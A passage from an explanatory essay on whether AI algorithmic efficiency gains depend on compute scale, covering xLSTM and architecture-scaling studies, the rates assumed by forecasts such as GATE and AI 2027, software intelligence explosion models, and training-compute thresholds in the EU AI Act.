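Newer recurrent networks don't seem to share the LSTM's disadvantage. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared a Transformer similar to Llama 2 with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a text in parallel during training. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs for each. Their smallest run used nearly 30 times as much compute as the largest LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment.

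At every budget, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer. With about 22 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer. With more text per parameter, the difference shrank to between 0.001 and 0.002. (These exponents are lower than the others because Beck and colleagues did not subtract a floor, so only the ratio within each study is comparable.)

The table applies the formula to the exponents from all three studies.

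| Older and newer method | Change in the gain for 10× compute | For 1,000,000× compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer, text | 1.9× | 48× |
| LSTM to Transformer, speech | 1.4× | 8× |
| Retro to modern Transformer, text | 1.1× | 1.8× |
| Transformer to xLSTM, text | 0.86× | 0.41× |

The last row suggests that xLSTM's advantage slowly shrinks, but this depends on a difference of 0.003 between two rounded numbers with no error margins. At 110 tokens per parameter, the advantage would shrink by only about 5% for each tenfold increase. It is safer to conclude that xLSTM and the Transformer scale in nearly the same way.

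At the same size, the best xLSTM and Transformer models had about the same loss, but xLSTM needed less compute, so its lead seems to come from this saving rather than from learning more per parameter. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the compute a Transformer needs for attention, but only doubles the compute xLSTM needs. The main comparison used texts of 8,192 tokens. xLSTM's advantage was smaller on shorter texts and larger on longer ones, so the gain depends on text length as well as scale.

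The comparison may also favour xLSTM. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that helped develop it, and they took the training recipe for both architectures from an earlier xLSTM model. The LSTM baseline had the reverse problem, because the Transformer had the better-developed recipe. Beck and colleagues also mention two studies from 2024. One found that architectures whose compute grows in proportion to text length scaled about as well as Transformers, and the other found that hybrids of the two kinds could do better than Transformers.

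Together these results suggest that the old LSTM's flat slope came from its particular design or training, not from a weakness of recurrent networks in general. The 3,360× gain over the LSTM therefore partly reflects how poor a baseline the LSTM becomes at large compute scales.

### Ten families at five sizes

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested scaling on the widest range of architectures. They trained more than 100 models from ten families, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The families included several Transformer variants, two kinds of convolutional network and the MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between tokens with simple layers instead of attention. All the models used the same code, training text and optimiser as the T5 models, and trained for the same number of steps.

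The standard Transformer improved fastest with scale. Several alternatives matched or beat it at small sizes but fell behind at larger ones. The table shows compute-equivalent gains over the standard Transformer, calculated from some of the published losses by interpolating between the Transformer's results. A value below 1 means the alternative needs more compute than the Transformer to reach the same loss.

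| Architecture | Small model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| GLU-Transformer, with a relative of SwiGLU | 1.2× | 1.0× |
| Evolved Transformer, from an automated search | 0.83× | 0.66× |
| Lightweight convolutions | 0.80× | 0.15× |
| Performer, with cheaper attention | 0.37× | 0.08× |

Lightweight convolutions look slightly worse than the Transformer in a small model, but in the largest they need nearly seven times as much compute. The Performer was designed to save computation on long texts, yet its disadvantage here grew from about 3× to 12×.

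The GLU result is less clear because the gain was between 1.2× and 1.4× at the four smaller sizes and vanished only at the largest. That could be a real effect of scale or one unlucky run. A bad configuration can also distort a slope. The largest Switch Transformer had a worse loss than the next size down, and Tay and colleagues warn readers not to trust that point because they had scaled the model poorly.

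These slopes are not equivalent to the exponents in the other studies, because Tay and colleagues did not look for the best balance of size and data at each budget or retune the recipe for each family. The recipe came from work on standard Transformers, which may have helped the Transformer most at the largest sizes. Even so, a growing disadvantage this large would be hard to explain by tuning alone.

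Performance on tasks can scale differently from loss. As a version of ALBERT, which reuses one set of weights in every layer, grew from small to large, its pretraining loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20, but its score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 77 to 27. Reusing weights between the two halves of the network may partly explain the drop, but anyone who measured only the loss would have reported a modest improvement.

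Some networks may have become famous because their gains grow with compute. Developers were expanding their compute budgets while they chose between architectures, so they had reason to keep the ones that improved most with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best with large budgets because budgets were growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do. The Transformer's gain, which grows with compute, would then be a poor guide to the next important method, because researchers might choose that method for different reasons.

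## What forecasts and compute thresholds assume

Forecasters usually need a single figure for algorithmic progress, even if the gains vary between networks, tasks and compute scales. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, for example, estimates how many FLOPs developers can afford each year, then adjusts that number for better algorithms to get effective compute. Suppose compute budgets grow 4.5× a year. Effective compute then grows about 2,500× in three years if efficiency grows 3× a year, but only about 300× if efficiency grows 1.5× a year.

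### Where two forecasts get their rates

*GATE* reduces algorithmic progress to one number, S, which is how many effective FLOPs one real FLOP is worth. S starts at 1 in 2025 and grows at the rate

θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

where I is yearly spending on software research and θ, φ and λ are constants. Epoch AI, which built the model, chose θ so that growth starts at 70% a year. Growth compounds continuously in the model, so at that rate S would double in about a year. The paper gives no single source for the 70%, but it cites Hernandez and Brown, Erdil and Besiroglu, and Ho and colleagues for the claim that the compute needed for a fixed score halves every 9 to 16 months.

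Those studies cover image classifiers and language models, but in GATE, S multiplies all the AI computing in the economy, whether used to train models or run them. The paper acknowledges that a single number can't capture how improvements vary across compute scales.

The rate does change over time, because a positive φ makes further gains harder to find as S rises. With the values behind the 70% (φ = 0.32 and λ = 0.14), keeping the same growth rate after a tenfold rise in S would take about 190 times as much research spending. S also has an upper limit, by default 10,000, which the paper calls highly speculative. One argument for a high limit is based on a comparison between ViT-Huge/14, a vision Transformer that took 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train, and a rough theoretical minimum of 10¹¹ FLOPs for ImageNet. That leaves room for ten orders of magnitude of progress, but the estimate comes from one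 network and one dataset.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research by the end of 2027. One of its supplements, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), assumed that better algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and more compute for the other half. In May 2025 Lifland raised the algorithmic share to 55%. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware progress* (Lifland, 2025) explains the figure using estimates that efficiency grows 6.3× a year and compute 4.5×. The share is ln 6.3 / (ln 6.3 + ln 4.5), or 0.55.

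Lifland's evidence included Ho and colleagues' estimate, a few pairs of well-known language models, and successive versions of one model family, Qwen. The compute needed for a fixed score mostly fell by 2.5× to 3.5× a year on general tests, but by more than 10× in mathematics and coding. He settled on about 4× a year, giving only a little weight to mathematics and coding even though the forecast is about coding.

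He then raised the 4× to 6.3× to allow for gains that grow with compute, such as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, though he says he is highly uncertain about the size of this adjustment. The extra factor of about 1.6 a year should last only as long as compute keeps growing at the same pace. Lifland expects compute growth to slow from 4.5× to 1.55× a year between 2028 and 2031. If the extra gain follows a power law in compute, it would then shrink to about 1.14× a year. Algorithmic progress does slow in his updated model during that period, but the slowdown comes from slower growth in research labour and compute, not from a shrinking extra gain.

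The algorithmic share of progress matters because automating research speeds up only that part. If AI systems made algorithms improve five times as fast, a 55% share would make overall progress 0.55 × 5 + 0.45, or 3.2 times as fast. With an efficiency gain of 1.5× a year instead of 6.3×, the share would be 21% and overall progress would be 1.8 times as fast.

Small errors in the share hardly change the forecast. Raising it from 50% to 55% cut one to three months from the median time to a superhuman coder, an AI that codes as well as a company's best engineer but much faster and more cheaply. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research added 8 to 13 months. The original version assumed that the growth of compute and algorithms would halve from about 2028. A critic in *comments on ai 2027* called the resulting rates implausible, and the reply was that they were quick guesses with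 little effect on the median.

Gundlach and colleagues cite AI 2027 and GATE as forecasts that assume smooth exponential gains regardless of compute level. This is partly fair, because both start from one general rate, but neither keeps that rate constant, and Lifland explicitly tried to allow for scale.

### Whether software can improve without more compute

In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve AI software, the better software provides more or smarter AI researchers, and the cycle accelerates without additional chips. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another AI 2027 supplement, assumes that training compute does not increase after a superhuman coder arrives. Its median forecast is that superintelligence follows about a year later.

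The forecasters first estimate how long human researchers would need for each step, then divide by how much AI would speed up the work. A superhuman coder might write code 100 times as fast, but they expect it to speed up research only about fivefold, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. They estimate a 25-fold speedup from an AI that matches the best human researchers. Their estimates of the human-only times are based mostly on judgement. For some barriers, they cite the past decade of progress, including the advance from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a later game-playing system. Compute was growing throughout that decade, so it may be a poor guide to progress with fixed compute.

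Other models of the explosion depend more directly on measured efficiency gains. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, presents one such model. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to AI 2027's forecasts, that model relies mainly on trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given performance. The central quantity in such models is the return to research, r. Doubling the total research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is 1, doubling the research doubles efficiency, so the same compute can run twice as many AI researchers and each doubling takes as long as the last. The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

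Some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it. They assume that efficiency has grown about 3× a year, as Epoch AI's 2026 review points out. The review's author thinks 10× is closer and expects the correction to raise r several-fold. But it may only about double r, because r is a ratio of growth rates, and the growth rate at 10× a year is 2.1 times the rate at 3× (ln 10 / ln 3).

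Scale-dependent gains would lower r, because the models treat efficiency that came from larger training runs as a product of research. That part of the growth would stop if compute were fixed. Forethought estimates that a constant budget of 10¹⁸ FLOPs roughly halves the past rate of progress. Halving r accordingly would nearly cancel the increase from using 10× a year, although the estimates behind the two corrections are hard to compare.

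Limited compute can also make new algorithms harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment. An Epoch AI author gives the example of reasoning training, which would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. Barnett (2025) argues in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress because researchers need it for experiments.

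AI 2027 includes part of this bottleneck. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expects the leading company's share of compute spent on research experiments to rise from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. Only about 6% goes to running the AI researchers, because more of them would have too little compute for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* goes further and treats experiment compute, E, as the only input to algorithmic progress:

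dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and β and λ are positive constants. In steady growth, A grows λ/β times as fast as E, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of efficiency. The equation still assumes that a method gives the same gain at every training budget. Epoch AI's author knows of no model of the explosion that counts larger training runs as a separate source of efficiency.

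One reply to the bottleneck argument is that automated researchers might find many improvements that work at a fixed budget, or a single one that scales much better than the Transformer. Epoch AI's author suspects that both are hard, since people would otherwise have found them already, but doesn't rule out that a very large number of very capable AI researchers could find them. Gains from better data may also depend less on scale. For example, AI systems might make rapid progress by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The AI Futures Project adds that a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

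Forethought questions whether past progress at fixed compute is a good guide to future progress. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worthwhile, researchers have had years to search the set available at 10¹⁸ FLOPs but have not been able to search the set available at 10³². An explosion that began after a large increase in compute might yield many improvements that nobody could test before. Scale dependence could therefore make an explosion more or less likely. This is a reasonable objection to extrapolating the slow rate, but it is not evidence that the unexplored algorithms exist.

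Forecasts of an explosion vary. Epoch AI's author now considers one less likely than before, and gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some explosions take months and others stall until more compute is available. Lifland puts the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30%.

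The history of language models may be a poor guide to how later AI will develop. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, amount to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. Its author nevertheless expects a sudden takeoff, because they think a different kind of AI will replace language models and need very little compute.

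### Thresholds in training compute

Regulators use training compute to identify the most capable models because they can measure it before a model is released. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Its developer then has additional obligations to manage systemic risk. The European Parliament approved amendments to the Act on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* describes a central element of the amendments as the postponement of rules for high-risk systems, which are a separate category. *Beyond Training*, a paper from September 2026, still gives 10²⁵ FLOPs as the threshold.

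A fixed compute threshold covers less over time if algorithms improve. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), developers may become able to train a dangerous model below the threshold, so governments would have to lower it. The paper adds that the necessary computing cluster may eventually be too small for anyone to monitor. It cites efficiency gains of 3× to 60× a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 3×. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.

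The table shows how different rates of efficiency gain would change the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOPs today. The last column assumes 100 H100 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that speed.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years | Reduction | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ FLOPs | 1× | 3.2 years |
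| 1.5× | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | 3.4× | 11 months |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOPs | 27× | 6 weeks |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 216,000× | 8 minutes |

At 3× a year, a regulator trying to keep covering the same capability would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every two years. At 1.5×, the same cut would be due after nearly six years. The last row is hard to believe for a model trained from scratch, which suggests nobody should extend the 60× rate over several years.

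The dependence of efficiency gains on scale is a reason to expect compute thresholds to erode more slowly. When developers train the same Transformer with larger budgets, its measured gain over an LSTM rises. But the compute it needs to reach the old capability stays the same, so the threshold doesn't erode.

A new method would weaken the threshold, but possibly by less than its gain at the frontier suggests. If an architecture had a 10× gain at 10²⁷ FLOPs, and that gain grew with compute as quickly as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, its gain at 10²⁵ FLOPs would be only about 2.8×.

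Forethought applies this reasoning to a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOPs. The proposal would also restrict algorithmic research, partly because it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. If much of that 3× came from scaling up, a cap on compute would stay effective for longer, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. But it would be harder to hold back algorithms while compute kept growing because, Forethought argues, even a badly implemented Transformer would beat an LSTM at today's budgets by enough for somebody to notice.

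The evidence that efficiency gains are small at low compute comes from budgets far below any legal threshold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, which one H100 performs in ten seconds, algorithms may have improved only 20× in about a decade, less than the 32× they attribute to hardware. Nobody has measured how quickly new methods reduce the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOPs.

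Developers can also stay below a threshold without a better training algorithm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, the reuse of existing models, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Developers can also use more computation when a model runs. In GATE, multiplying that computation by ι has the same effect as multiplying training compute by ι^(1/m), with m between about 1 and 2. If m is 2, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs and run with 100 times the usual computation would match one trained with 10²⁵. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing threshold regime attaches obligations to this kind of computation.

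In the EU, however, the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on local companies. Growing budgets were also taking more models past 10²⁵ FLOPs. A regulator who wants to cover only the few most advanced models has to raise the threshold as budgets grow. Covering every model with a particular dangerous capability requires lowering it as algorithms improve.

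*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends thresholds that governments can readily update. The AI Act already requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware, but Article 51 doesn't specify how to measure either. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.
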